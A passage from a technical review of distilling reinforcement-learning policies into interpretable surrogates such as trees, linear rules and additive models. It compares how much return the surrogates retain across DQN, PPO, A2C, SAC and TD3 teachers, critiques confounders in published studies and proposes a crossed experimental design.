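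One possible explanation is that the PPO and A2C networks received rescaled inputs, with each feature shifted and divided by its standard deviation, as is common when training such networks. The A2C rule would then push left whenever the speed is more than about 0.12 standard deviations below its average, which is close to pushing in the direction of motion. However, the paper does not mention rescaling, and its captions place the boundaries in the original state space.

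A misprint is also possible, since dividing the position weight and the constant by 100 would make both rules sensible. The project page repeats the PPO rule with the same numbers, as an example of a policy that people can validate.

A smaller problem is that Li and colleagues describe two actions, left (0) and right (1), but the standard MountainCar has three: left (0), coast (1) and right (2). Without renumbering the actions, even the DQN rule would make the car in the standard version coast whenever it should push right.

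### Boundary points labelled by the teacher

In October 2025, Qian and Zhao extended SILVER to Atari games. When there are only two actions, a boundary separates one from the other. MsPacman has nine actions, so a state can lie near several clusters, and its position among the Shapley vectors no longer shows which action it belongs to. Qian and Zhao therefore label each boundary state with the teacher's action, then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled states.

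The method selects one boundary point for each pair of actions, so MsPacman's nine actions give 36 training states, chosen from 1,000 episodes. A logistic regression with 16 features and nine actions has 153 weights, more than four for every training state. A surrogate fitted to so few states depends heavily on which ones the method selects. This may be one reason fidelity and return diverged so much in the results.

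### ReShap

ReShap, which Qian, Guo and Zhao introduced in 2026, fits the surrogate to every state in 1,000 episodes of the teacher's play, paired with the teacher's action, rather than to the boundary points. For one MsPacman teacher, that meant 173,506 states instead of 36. ReShap still computes Shapley values, but only to show which features influence the teacher, not to fit the surrogate. Its fitting procedure is therefore ordinary behaviour cloning.

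Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on CartPole over 100 episodes and found similar performance. Both produce linear rules, so their weights can also be compared. The table shows each weight divided by the weight of the angular velocity.

| Teacher | Method | Position | Velocity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | SILVER | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| DQN | ReShap | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| PPO | SILVER | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
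| PPO | ReShap | 0.15 | 0.94 | 6.52 |
| A2C | SILVER | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| A2C | ReShap | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

Each weight has the same sign under both methods, so fitting a line to all the recorded states gives the same kind of rule as choosing states by their Shapley values. The differences in the weights' sizes are harder to interpret, because the two methods' surrogates probably imitate different networks. Qian and colleagues trained new teachers but list the coefficients that Li and colleagues had published.

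The constant in ReShap's A2C rule is −0.498, which is odd next to the 0.594 for DQN and 0.508 for PPO. The DQN and PPO constants are close to 0.5, the value at which the rule switches from left to right, so when the pole is upright and at rest, the switch occurs with the cart near the centre. For A2C, it occurs about 1.2 units to the right of centre. Either the minus sign is a misprint or the A2C teacher kept the cart well off-centre.

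The main experiments used two Atari games and LunarLander. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Task | Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
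| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The table omits the A2C teachers for the Atari games. These teachers always chose the same action, whatever was on the screen, so their Shapley values were negligible for all features. PPO is therefore the only on-policy algorithm with an informative result on these games.

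The trees did well on both games with both DQN and PPO. However, the training setup clips every Atari reward to −1, 0 or 1. If the reported returns also use clipped rewards, eating a ghost in MsPacman counts as much as eating a pellet, although it is worth far more points in the game. A surrogate could then earn far fewer game points than its teacher and still appear to match it.

### Why linear regression collapses

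ReShap's linear regression predicts the number of the action and rounds it to the nearest valid one. This works with two actions. With four, it suffers from the numbering problem in SILVER's proof. The PPO surrogate for LunarLander is

```
f = 1.81 - 0.0252*x - 0.575*y - 0.676*x_speed - 2.69*y_speed
    + 1.12*angle + 4.57*angular_velocity - 0.536*left_leg - 1.12*right_leg
```

where the last two features are 1 if that leg touches the ground. Take an upright lander directly above the pad at a height of 0.5, with no sideways motion or rotation. If it descends at a speed of 0.3, f is 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the surrogate fires the main engine to slow the fall. If it descends at 0.6, f is 3.1, and the surrogate fires the right engine instead. A faster fall makes it stop braking, simply because 3 comes after 2.

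The DQN surrogate has a different fault. It hardly reacts to how fast the lander is falling, because its weight for vertical speed is only −0.0293, the smallest in the formula. Yet the Shapley analysis ranked vertical speed as the most influential feature for all three teachers. A linear formula for the action number can miss a strong influence if, for example, falling faster makes the teacher switch from action 3 to action 2 in some states and from 0 to 2 in others, so that the effects on the number partly cancel.

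Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action and choosing the highest. Its boundaries are still linear, so the difference between the last two columns of the table comes mostly from how each method treats actions. On LunarLander with a PPO teacher, the logistic regression surrogate keeps nearly all of the return, while the other surrogate crashes.

### LunarLander with a DQN teacher

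The tree copied from the DQN teacher agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states but achieved 198.4% of the teacher's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one, and they don't claim that trees are the better surrogates for this task.

Qian and colleagues do not report the teacher's return alongside these percentages. Even good landers rarely earn much more than 300 points, so a surrogate that earns 198.4% of its teacher's return implies a teacher that earns at most about 150, below the 200 points that count as solving the task. They also call the DQN and A2C teachers weaker agents.

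With a teacher at 150 points, the tree would have earned 68. If a random policy scores about −200, the tree's normalised score would be 77%. With a teacher at 30 points, the tree would have earned 14, for a normalised score of 93%. So 45.6% could describe a serious loss or a fairly small one. The 198.4% is similarly uncertain, since it corresponds to a normalised score of 142% with a teacher at 150 points and 113% with a teacher at 30.

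### How readable the surrogates are

In ReShap's Atari surrogates, a convolutional network, the type usually used for images, first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, or features. The tree or formula then chooses an action from these features. A typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The surrogate replaces only the last part of the teacher's decision, from the features to the action, and still needs a neural network to run.

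Qian and colleagues also printed the trees only to a depth of three, but the reported returns come from the full trees. A tree fitted to more than 100,000 states without a size limit can have thousands of leaves, so the results do not show how much return a tree small enough to read would keep.

They also ran a study in which 50 participants looked at four MsPacman states and worked out which action a decision tree would choose. They recorded the participants' answers, response times and trust in the tree, rated from 1 to 5. The state in the second question had values of 6,893 for feature 12, 765 for feature 4 and 6,188 for feature 2. These features don't appear in the part of ReShap's tree that Qian and colleagues walk through, where the thresholds are between about 1 and 20. The question matches the tree in Qian and Zhao's October 2025 paper, which tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173,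 then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305 and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. The state meets all three conditions, so the answer is action 7.

The study therefore seems to have tested a tree from the earlier method. The task also requires only three comparisons between numbers, which people can make without knowing what feature 12 represents. In a harder test, people would have to predict the agent's behaviour from the game screen or find a state where the tree makes a mistake.

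### The premises of the general claim

The claim that interpretable surrogates preserve performance for off-policy and on-policy algorithms depends on four premises, and these studies support them to different degrees.

- **The measure can detect a loss.** The CartPole results can't do this well because every surrogate reached the maximum. MountainCar could, but ten episodes are too few to measure a small loss. ReShap's percentages on LunarLander show that some surrogates lost return without showing how much.
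- **The tasks are varied.** Together, the studies cover two simple control problems, a lander and two Atari games. This is a reasonable range, but all five tasks have a short list of actions, and the linear rules of SILVER itself were tested only on the two simplest.
- **The result holds for several algorithms of each kind.** DQN is the only off-policy algorithm in any of these studies. PPO and A2C represent the on-policy ones, but A2C provides a usable result only on LunarLander and, if one accepts the unexplained formula, on MountainCar.
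- **The surrogate is readable.** The CartPole rules and the DQN rule for MountainCar clearly are. The Atari trees are not, since their features have no known meaning and their full size is unknown.

The logistic regression copied from PPO on LunarLander comes closest to meeting all of them. It has 36 weights for eight physical quantities, the task is not trivial, and it kept 99.1% of its teacher's return. On the same task, the same kind of surrogate kept only 44.9% for A2C, the other on-policy algorithm, so the result depended on more than whether the teacher had learned on-policy.

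## Retention compared across training algorithms

Like ReShap, several larger studies apply one copying procedure to teachers trained with two or more algorithms, and retention appears to differ widely by algorithm. In one study, trees copied from SAC teachers keep about three quarters of the return on average, while trees copied from PPO teachers lose none. Most of this gap is due to the tasks, which were different for each algorithm.

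### The largest benchmark

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark used teachers trained by PPO and DQN on classic control, by SAC on the MuJoCo robots, and by DQN on Atari games with object positions. The surrogates were linear policies, axis-parallel trees, oblique trees and small neural networks.

Surrogates fitted with DAgger scored higher on average than those fitted by behaviour cloning, as the theory predicts for surrogates too small to reproduce their teachers.

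On classic control, the surrogates kept nearly all of their teachers' return. On MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, although some individual surrogates may have matched their teachers. No family of surrogates did best on every task. The results of a study that fits only trees therefore depend both on how easy each teacher is to copy and on how well trees suit each task.

This design always pairs SAC with MuJoCo, so either could explain the surrogates' shortfall on the robot tasks. DQN is more informative because it trained the teacher policies for two groups of tasks. Surrogates kept nearly all of the teachers' performance in one group but not in the other, which suggests that the difference comes from the task, since the algorithm was the same.

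### INTERPRETER's results

INTERPRETER, the 2024 method for small oblique trees, covered the same three groups a year earlier, but its Atari teachers were trained with PPO. In each run, Kohler and colleagues fitted ten trees, adding 10,000 steps of play before each fit, and kept the best-scoring tree. They repeated most experiments three to five times.

| Tasks | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | PPO | trees consistently beat their teachers |
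| Classic control | DQN | low and noisy scores |
| Atari from object positions | PPO | trees with 64 nodes match or beat the teacher in 6 of 8 games |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer | SAC | trees match the teacher |
| Walker2d, Hopper | SAC | trees fail to control the robot |

The DQN agents in the first two rows had not converged in training, and Kohler and colleagues attribute the noisy results to this. A half-trained teacher gives the tree poor actions to copy and can also make the normalised score unstable, so the apparent advantage of on-policy teachers in these rows may not be due to the training algorithm.

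The PPO result may be inflated. The paper averages its scores over tasks and describes them as returns "normalized by the oracle", meaning the teacher. If this means dividing each tree's return by the teacher's, worse trees would score higher in MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, where returns are negative. Keeping the best of ten trees may add a smaller upward bias.

On Atari, the paper calls the scores in the remaining two games comparable to the teacher's, but it also reports that no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher on Tennis. When Kohler and colleagues allowed only axis-parallel tests, which each use a single feature, no tree came close to the PPO teachers, however many nodes it had. Trees with oblique tests, which combine features, had kept nearly all of the same teachers' performance, so the restriction alone caused the large loss.

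### Ten teachers and their trees

The ten networks that Ringer and Tokic copied were trained with four different algorithms. Their paper plots the returns of random policies but doesn't list the values, so the normalised scores below use other baselines.

| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Actions | Teacher | Tree | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | PPO | discrete | −84 | −86 | 99.5% |
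| CartPole | PPO | discrete | 500 | 488 | 97.5% |
| LunarLander | PPO | discrete | 149 | 233 | about 124% |
| Pendulum | PPO | continuous | −174 | −207 | over 90% |
| MountainCar | DQN | discrete | −101 | −102 | 99% |
| MountainCarContinuous | SAC | continuous | 94 | 94 | 100% |
| LunarLanderContinuous | SAC | continuous | 262 | 236 | about 94% |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | continuous | 8,898 | 5,023 | 58% |
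| Walker2d | SAC | continuous | 3,917 | 1,815 | about 46% |
| Swimmer | TD3 | continuous | 355 | 355 | 100% |

The baselines for MountainCar and HalfCheetah are the random returns given earlier, −200 and −280. Acrobot's baseline is −500, the lowest possible return, and the baseline for both versions of LunarLander is roughly −200. The baselines for CartPole and Walker2d are about 20 and 0, because a random policy lets the pole and the robot fall almost immediately. If the tree and its teacher have the same return, the score is 100% whatever the baseline.

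For Pendulum, a bound on the random policy's return is enough, because the score would fall below 90% only if that return were above about −500. By the reward formula that Ringer and Tokic quote, a pendulum hanging straight down loses π², or about 9.9 points, at each of the 200 steps, for a total of nearly −2,000. A random policy spends much of its time near that position.

On average, surrogates retained about 75% of their teachers' performance for SAC and slightly over 100% for PPO. SAC's average was pulled down by large losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where only SAC supplied teachers. On its other two tasks, SAC averaged 97%. Surrogates for the other two off-policy algorithms, DQN and TD3, lost at most 1%, and TD3's was tested on Swimmer, a MuJoCo robot like HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic attribute the two large losses to the limit of 1,024 leaves per tree, not to SAC.

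The two versions of LunarLander show how much retention depends on the teacher's quality. The trees earned almost the same return, 233 and 236, but retention was 124% for PPO and 94% for SAC. The PPO teacher averaged only 149, too little to solve the task, while the SAC teacher averaged 262. Ranking the algorithms by retention would therefore put PPO far ahead despite the similar returns of the trees.

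### Two tasks in a mobile network

Open RAN is a design for mobile phone networks in which software from different suppliers can control the radio equipment. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled two teachers for such a network and tested the surrogates on an indoor 5G system with 14 phones. The first teacher, trained with PPO, divides radio capacity among three classes of traffic, which is a continuous action. The second, trained with Double DQN, decides whether a phone should stay with its current cell or switch to a neighbouring one. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values.

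DeRAN first uses small neural networks to condense the raw measurements into four or five named quantities, such as the load on the target cell. It then fits formulas to the PPO teacher's outputs, or if-then rules to the DQN teacher's. Finally, a "shield" corrects actions that break a constraint and replaces risky ones with past actions that were safe.

The formulas kept 78% of the PPO teacher's reward, and the rules kept 87% of the DQN teacher's. When Lu and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time, the gap between the two tasks also changed, so the higher figure for DQN is not enough to show that the off-policy teacher was easier to copy.

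| Surrogate | Capacity (PPO) | Switching cells (Double DQN) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78% | 87% |
| Small neural network in place of the formulas or rules | 87% | 87% |
| Linear function in their place | 74% | 79% |
| Full system without the shield | 62% | 80% |
| Formulas or rules fitted to the raw measurements | 58% | 54% |

When the surrogate is a neural network, retention is the same on both tasks. The nine-point gap in the full system therefore has more to do with how well formulas and rules express the two policies than with how PPO and DQN learn. When the formulas and rules take only the raw measurements as input, retention is slightly higher for the PPO teacher's surrogate.

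Lu and colleagues also fitted two older methods to the same recordings of the teachers. SYMBXRL, which builds a graph of logical statements, reached 73% of the PPO teacher's median reward and 72% of the DQN teacher's. Metis, which fits a decision tree to the raw measurements, reached 51% and 59%.

All these percentages depend on where zero is on the reward scale. The formula for the cell-switching reward only subtracts penalties, so the reward can't be positive, but the reported medians are 0.70 for the surrogate and 0.76 for its teacher. Lu and colleagues must have rescaled the rewards, but they don't explain how. This problem affects comparisons between the two tasks more than comparisons between surrogates of the same teacher.

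### Why the algorithms taught different tasks

The training algorithm is confounded with the task here: the two vary together, so the data cannot show which one caused a difference in retention. The reason is often practical. In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees to imitate DQN, PPO and TD3 agents on seven control tasks. They write that they needed all three algorithms because none solved every task, and they picked one successful agent for each task.

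Engelhardt and colleagues looked for the smallest tree depth that reached a performance target, rather than fixing the tree's size and measuring how much performance was lost. Their main method resembles DAgger. Each round, it fits ten trees, runs the best tree so far, and has the teacher label 1,000 of the states that tree visited. The depths below are for oblique trees, and a depth of 1 means a single test.

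| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Depth needed to solve the task | Depth needed to beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | DQN | 1 | 1 |
| MountainCar | DQN | 1 | 4 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | DQN | 7 | more than 10 |
| CartPole | PPO | 1 | 1 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 2 | 3 |
| MountainCarContinuous | TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | TD3 | 5 | 6 |

To solve their tasks, surrogate trees needed an average depth of 3 for DQN teachers, 3 for TD3 and 1.5 for PPO. The DQN trees ranged in depth from one to seven. The deepest was for CartPole-SwingUp, where the cart has to swing a hanging pole upright before balancing it. If the PPO teacher had been trained on CartPole-SwingUp instead of CartPole, and the tree had again needed a depth of seven, PPO's average would have been 4.5.

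The task is the largest confounder, but three others come with the algorithm:

- **Type of action.** A comparison of DQN with SAC or TD3 also compares discrete with continuous actions, which bring difficulties of their own.
- **Quality of the teacher.** INTERPRETER's DQN teachers had not converged, and the PPO teacher that Ringer and Tokic used on LunarLander had not solved the task.
- **Size of the network.** Engelhardt and colleagues kept the default settings of a popular software library. Their DQN network for MountainCar had 67,328 weights, while a PPO policy for CartPole with the default layers has 4,610.

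A larger network can draw more complicated boundaries between actions, even when the task doesn't need them. Engelhardt and colleagues' plot of the DQN teacher for MountainCar shows patches of odd behaviour at combinations of position and speed that the car never reaches. These patches hurt one of their other methods, which queried the teacher at random points in a box around the visited states. The DAgger-like method never queried the teacher in those patches. So even if some algorithm produces more irregular policies, the effect on retention may depend on how the researcher collects states.

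### Tasks with teachers from more than one algorithm

A few tasks appear with different algorithms in different papers. For HalfCheetah, the PPO result comes from the VIPER experiments of Bastani and colleagues.

| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Teacher | Tree | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | SAC | 94 | 94 | Ringer and Tokic |
| MountainCarContinuous | TD3 | 93.5 | 94.2 | Engelhardt and colleagues |
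| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,898 | 5,023 | Ringer and Tokic |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 4,189 | 4,014 | Bastani and colleagues |

Policies for MountainCarContinuous are easy to copy whether they were trained with TD3 or SAC. The same holds for Swimmer, where Ringer and Tokic's tree matched a TD3 teacher and INTERPRETER's trees matched a SAC teacher.

On HalfCheetah, the PPO teacher's tree kept 96% of the return and the SAC teacher's tree 56%. But the SAC teacher's tree ran faster, with 1,000 points more, and it was also much smaller, since 1,024 leaves make at most 2,047 nodes and the other tree had 9,757. The SAC teacher was simply more than twice as good, so its tree had more to lose. Someone who wants a readable policy that runs fast would choose the tree with the lower retention. (The two papers may have used different versions of the task, which would shift the returns somewhat.)

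INTERPRETER reports a third result for HalfCheetah, where its small oblique trees matched a SAC teacher. Published retention for SAC on this task therefore ranges from 56% to about 100%. The training algorithm can't explain this difference, because both teams used SAC agents from the same software library, perhaps even the same network. Ringer and Tokic say that they followed INTERPRETER's procedure, but they describe fitting a standard tree to a collection of the teacher's own states and actions. If they left out the oblique tests, the rounds of DAgger or both, that could explain the difference.

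Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because the copying procedure stays the same. Nearly all of them compare DQN with PPO. The 2025 benchmark and INTERPRETER do this on classic control tasks. Li and colleagues compare the two for linear rules on CartPole and MountainCar, and add A2C as a third algorithm. These studies suggest that, on small control problems, a simple surrogate can keep nearly all the return of a well-trained DQN or PPO teacher.

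These studies don't show whether surrogates retain more performance from off-policy or on-policy algorithms, because surrogates for both reach the maximum on the easiest tasks, INTERPRETER's DQN teachers were undertrained, and the benchmark's averages for PPO include tasks that DQN can't handle. Qian and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by testing the same surrogates with three algorithms on LunarLander, but trees kept the most return for PPO and logistic regression kept the most for DQN.

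Even if surrogate policies clearly retained more of PPO's performance than of DQN's, the result would not show why, because the two algorithms differ in much more than where their training data come from.

### A crossed design

To separate the algorithm's effect from the task's, a study would have to train every algorithm on every task it can handle. Standard DQN and standard SAC have no task in common, because DQN works only with discrete actions and SAC only with continuous ones. PPO and A2C work with both, so they can link the two groups of tasks.

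| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | DQN | SAC, TD3 |
| On-policy | PPO, A2C | PPO, A2C |

LunarLander and MountainCar each have a version with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. Comparing PPO's results on the two versions of LunarLander would show how much the type of action matters when the algorithm stays the same, although the versions also differ in other ways.

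The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Train many networks per algorithm and task, all with hidden layers of the same size, and save copies of each network during training.
2. From the saved copies, choose teachers with similar returns, well above a random policy and below the task's maximum.
3. Distil every teacher with behaviour cloning and with plain DAgger, which accept all these algorithms, using the same number of labelled states and the same types and sizes of surrogate.
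4. Measure teachers and surrogates on fresh episodes with shared starting states.

Because step 2 matches the teachers, the study tests whether two equally good policies are equally easy to copy. A practitioner choosing an algorithm cares more about the return of the final surrogate, so a better teacher counts as part of the algorithm's benefit. Researchers can answer both questions with the same trained networks if they also distil the final, unmatched teachers.

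The teachers should also choose actions the same way during tests. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distils PPO networks into logic programs and treats the performance gap between a teacher that samples its actions and the same teacher taking its most probable action as a separate quantity, which can be positive or negative. If a study samples actions for PPO and SAC teachers but not for DQN teachers, this gap becomes part of the apparent difference between algorithms.

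The normalised scores could then be split into parts:

```
score = average + task + algorithm + (task × algorithm) + teacher + surrogate + noise
```

The algorithm term measures whether surrogates of one algorithm's teachers, such as PPO's, keep more return across all tasks. The task × algorithm term measures advantages limited to particular tasks. If PPO were easier to copy on LunarLander but harder on HalfCheetah, the algorithm term could be zero even though the choice of algorithm mattered on both. The teacher term covers differences between networks that the same algorithm trained on the same task. With only one teacher per algorithm and task, as in Ringer and Tokic's table, these differences can't be distinguished from an effect of the algorithm.

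The number of teachers needed depends on that variation. To detect a true difference d between two algorithms on one task, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a study needs about

```
n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.842)² · s² / d²
```

teachers per algorithm, where s is the standard deviation of the normalised score across teachers. If s were 0.1, a difference of 0.1 would take 16 teachers per algorithm, and a difference of 0.05 would take 63. Fitting trees is cheap, so training the teachers would make up most of the cost. Small tasks such as LunarLander would keep it manageable.

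The right-hand column of the table of algorithms is more useful for isolating the effect of off-policy learning, because all four of its algorithms are actor-critics. This removes one difference that complicates every comparison of DQN with PPO. SAC and PPO are the closest pair because both train stochastic policies with Gaussian actions, though varying the replay memory within one algorithm would test the effect more directly. None of the studies above copied both SAC and PPO teachers for the same continuous task.

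## Copying policies with continuous actions

SAC and TD3 always produce continuous actions, so if such actions are harder to copy, these algorithms will have lower average retention even if off-policy training has no effect.

### The staircase

A decision tree gives the same action in every state that reaches the same leaf, so a tree with K leaves can output at most K different actions. This doesn't matter in CartPole, which has only two actions. But a motor's torque can take any value in a range, and a tree that copies a policy for controlling it replaces smooth changes in torque with jumps between fixed values. Oblique tests don't remove this limit, because they only change the borders between leaves, and each leaf still outputs a single action.

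A teacher policy might observe one number x, between −1 and 1, and apply the force u = −x. A tree with four leaves splits the range into intervals of width 0.5 and outputs the teacher's force at the midpoint of each: 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 or −0.75. Its largest error, at the edges of the intervals, is 0.25. With K leaves and equal intervals, the largest error is 1/K, so halving it takes twice as many leaves.

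The errors near zero have a visible effect. Suppose that x drifts away from zero unless the controller pushes it back:

```
x_next = 1.1*x + 0.2*u
```

Under the teacher, x shrinks by 10% at every step. The four-leaf tree cannot apply a small enough force to do the same near zero. At x = 0.02 it applies a force of −0.25, which moves x to −0.028, and then a force of 0.25, which moves it back to about 0.019. x keeps jumping around zero within a band of ±0.05. With 16 leaves the band narrows to ±0.0125, but x still never settles at zero.

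When a robot has several joints, each leaf of the tree has to set all the torques at once. If a robot had six joints and each torque depended on a different feature in this way, a tree would need 4⁶ = 4,096 leaves for four levels per joint, and almost 17 million for 16 levels. A tree with 1,024 leaves would have about three levels per joint. Errors also combine across joints, so if all six torques are off by 0.25, the action is off by 0.25 × √6, or about 0.61, in Euclidean distance.

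Real robots are easier than this, because a running robot repeats a cycle of similar postures in which the joints move together. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) sorts the states of a TD3 policy for HalfCheetah into ten phases of this cycle and fits a separate additive model to each. It uses these models to explain the network and does not run them in its place. Fitting one tree per joint also saves leaves. Six trees with four leaves each give every joint four levels with only 24 leaves in total, but a reader then has to combine six trees to understand one movement.

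### Which errors cost return

CartPole shows that coarse actions can be good enough, so the size of the action error does not determine how much performance is lost. In *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared the best policy over all continuous actions with the best policy limited to a finite set. They proved that the two policies' values differ by at most a constant times the distance between the next states reachable with the full range of actions and those reachable with the finite set. They note that in cart-pendulums, drones and humanoids, a small change in the action can greatly alter the states that follow. When a robot arm pushes an object, quite different movements can have nearly the same result.

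Small errors grow in unstable systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some unstable systems, the error of a policy learned only from recordings grows exponentially with episode length, regardless of the learning method. It proves a similar result for stable systems, but only for smooth copies, which excludes trees. Neither result applies to DAgger, because it collects new labels from the teacher. Behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the recordings spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path.

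Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, studied copies that round each action to one of a finite set. If the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a certain sense, the loss from rounding is at most proportional to T² times the rounding error. Without stability, the loss can grow without limit. They also constructed a stable system in which rounding was accurate on average in the teacher's states but still led to a large loss. Regression trees could have the same problem, because they minimise average error without limiting the error in any single state.

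### A pendulum that never stands still

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* trained a decision tree to copy a TD3 teacher on Inverted Pendulum, a MuJoCo version of CartPole in which the force can take any value from −3 to 3. The tree had a maximum depth of 7, so it could output at most 128 different forces. Both the teacher and the tree scored the maximum of 1,000.

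Adding random noise to the teacher's actions during recording made the copying easier because the data then included recoveries from near-falls. Giving the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, also helped. A test on this sum corresponds to a slanted line on a plot of angle against angular velocity, so an axis-parallel tree can make the one oblique test it needs most.

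Engineers call the tree's rapid switching between opposite pushes bang-bang control. Under it, the pole never comes to rest. It swings between two angles on either side of the vertical in a steady oscillation, or limit cycle, much as x keeps jumping around zero in the example above. (The paper puts these angles at about ±0.5 radians, but it also says that an episode ends at 0.21 radians, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

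The return doesn't reflect any of this because the task gives one point per step for an upright pole, however the agent keeps it upright. The switching would wear out a real motor and waste energy. Alternating pushes of 1 and −1 cancel out on average, but the heat in an electric motor depends on the square of the current, so they heat the motor as much as a constant push of 1 would.

A reward may not reveal the problem even if it includes a penalty for force. In the Pendulum formula that Ringer and Tokic quote, the agent loses 0.001 times the squared torque at each step. The torque is at most 2, so a tree that used full torque for all 200 steps would lose only 0.8 points to this penalty, while its teacher scores −174. A penalty on the size of the force also doesn't depend on how often the force changes direction. Researchers could report the rate of sign changes and the average squared force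 alongside the return. Smoothing the tree's output with a filter, as suggested in the pendulum study, would also delay each correction, so the smoothed tree would need a new test.

Another remedy is a surrogate without steps. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) copies a TD3 teacher by dividing the states of MountainCarContinuous into 32 regions and fitting a linear formula in each. One such formula would reproduce the teacher u = −x exactly. The TD3 copy still switches more abruptly than its teacher between pushing left and right. *SINDy-RL* (2024) replaces a network of 4,674 parameters with a weighted sum of at most 55 simple terms, and some evidence suggests that the sum gives smoother control signals than the network. But one of its surrogates pushed too weakly over too wide a range of states and performed worse than its teacher.

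### A wind farm that balances the grid

Additive models also avoid large steps. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) compared them with trees as copies of a SAC teacher. A wind farm sells its forecast output a day ahead. For every 15-minute period, it then pays or receives money for the difference between what it sold and what it produced, at a price known only afterwards. When the grid has too much power, this price can fall below zero, and the farm gains by producing less than it sold.

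Every minute, the controller chooses how far to move the farm's power target from the schedule. It observes five numbers:

- the latest estimate of the price
- a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage
- the farm's accumulated deviation from its schedule in the current period
- the estimated error of the wind forecast
- the minute within the period

An episode lasts one period, and the reward is the price times the total deviation. Bruninx and colleagues used Belgian market data and measurements from the 370-megawatt Norther offshore wind farm for 2022 and 2023. They trained on the first 18 months and tested on the last six, in a simulator that includes the farm's own effect on the price.

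The surrogates were explainable boosting machines, additive models that can include heat maps for selected pairs of features. The full model has five curves and ten heat maps. The expert-designed model keeps one curve and six heat maps, chosen so that a market specialist could justify each effect. The full model tended to produce more when the farm was already above its schedule. This is reasonable if the excess is part of a deliberate strategy, but if it comes from a wrong wind forecast, the rule reinforces the error whether or not the grid needs the power. The expert-designed model combines the accumulated deviation with the forecast error to avoid this.

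Bruninx and colleagues also fitted the expert-designed model with a return-weighted loss:

```
loss = (1/M) · Σ w(g_i) · (teacher's action_i − surrogate's action_i)²
```

Here g_i is the payment for the period that contains minute i, and w turns it into a positive weight, so the surrogate copies the teacher more closely where the teacher earned more. Because some periods lose money under any controller, the weights were based on the teacher's extra profit over a simple price rule. Extreme values were capped, the result was rescaled to between −1 and 1, and an exponential function was applied. If no further scaling factor was used, the largest weight was only about seven times the smallest.

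Unlike VIPER's weight, this one works with SAC, but it does not measure how much a mistake would reduce the return. The return may be high because any action would have done well in that period. All 15 minutes of a period also share one payment, so a poor action in a profitable period gets a high weight.

The table gives each controller's cost in euros per megawatt of capacity per period. R² measures how closely a controller copies the teacher's continuous actions. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that does no better than always outputting the teacher's average action. The last two columns, calculated from the costs, give each controller's saving as a share of SAC's, first relative to no control and then relative to the price rule. The price rule changes the target only when the price estimate passes a fixed high or low threshold.

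| Controller | R² | Cost | Cost reduction | Share of SAC's saving | Share of SAC's gain over the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Price rule | – | 1.47 | 54% | 58% | 0% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% | 67% | 21% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% | 82% | 57% |
| Additive, full | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Additive, expert-designed | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% | 86% | 67% |
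| Additive, expert-designed, return-weighted | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% | 88% | 71% |
| SAC teacher | – | 0.21 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Bruninx and colleagues emphasise the 82% figure for the expert-designed, return-weighted model, but the full additive model cut costs by 89% and kept 95% of SAC's saving. The expert-designed model, in which every effect can be justified, saves 0.22 euros less per megawatt and period than the full model, which would come to about €2.9 million a year for a farm of Norther's size. The last column is the stricter measure of retention, because a farm that already uses the price rule gains only what a surrogate saves beyond that rule.

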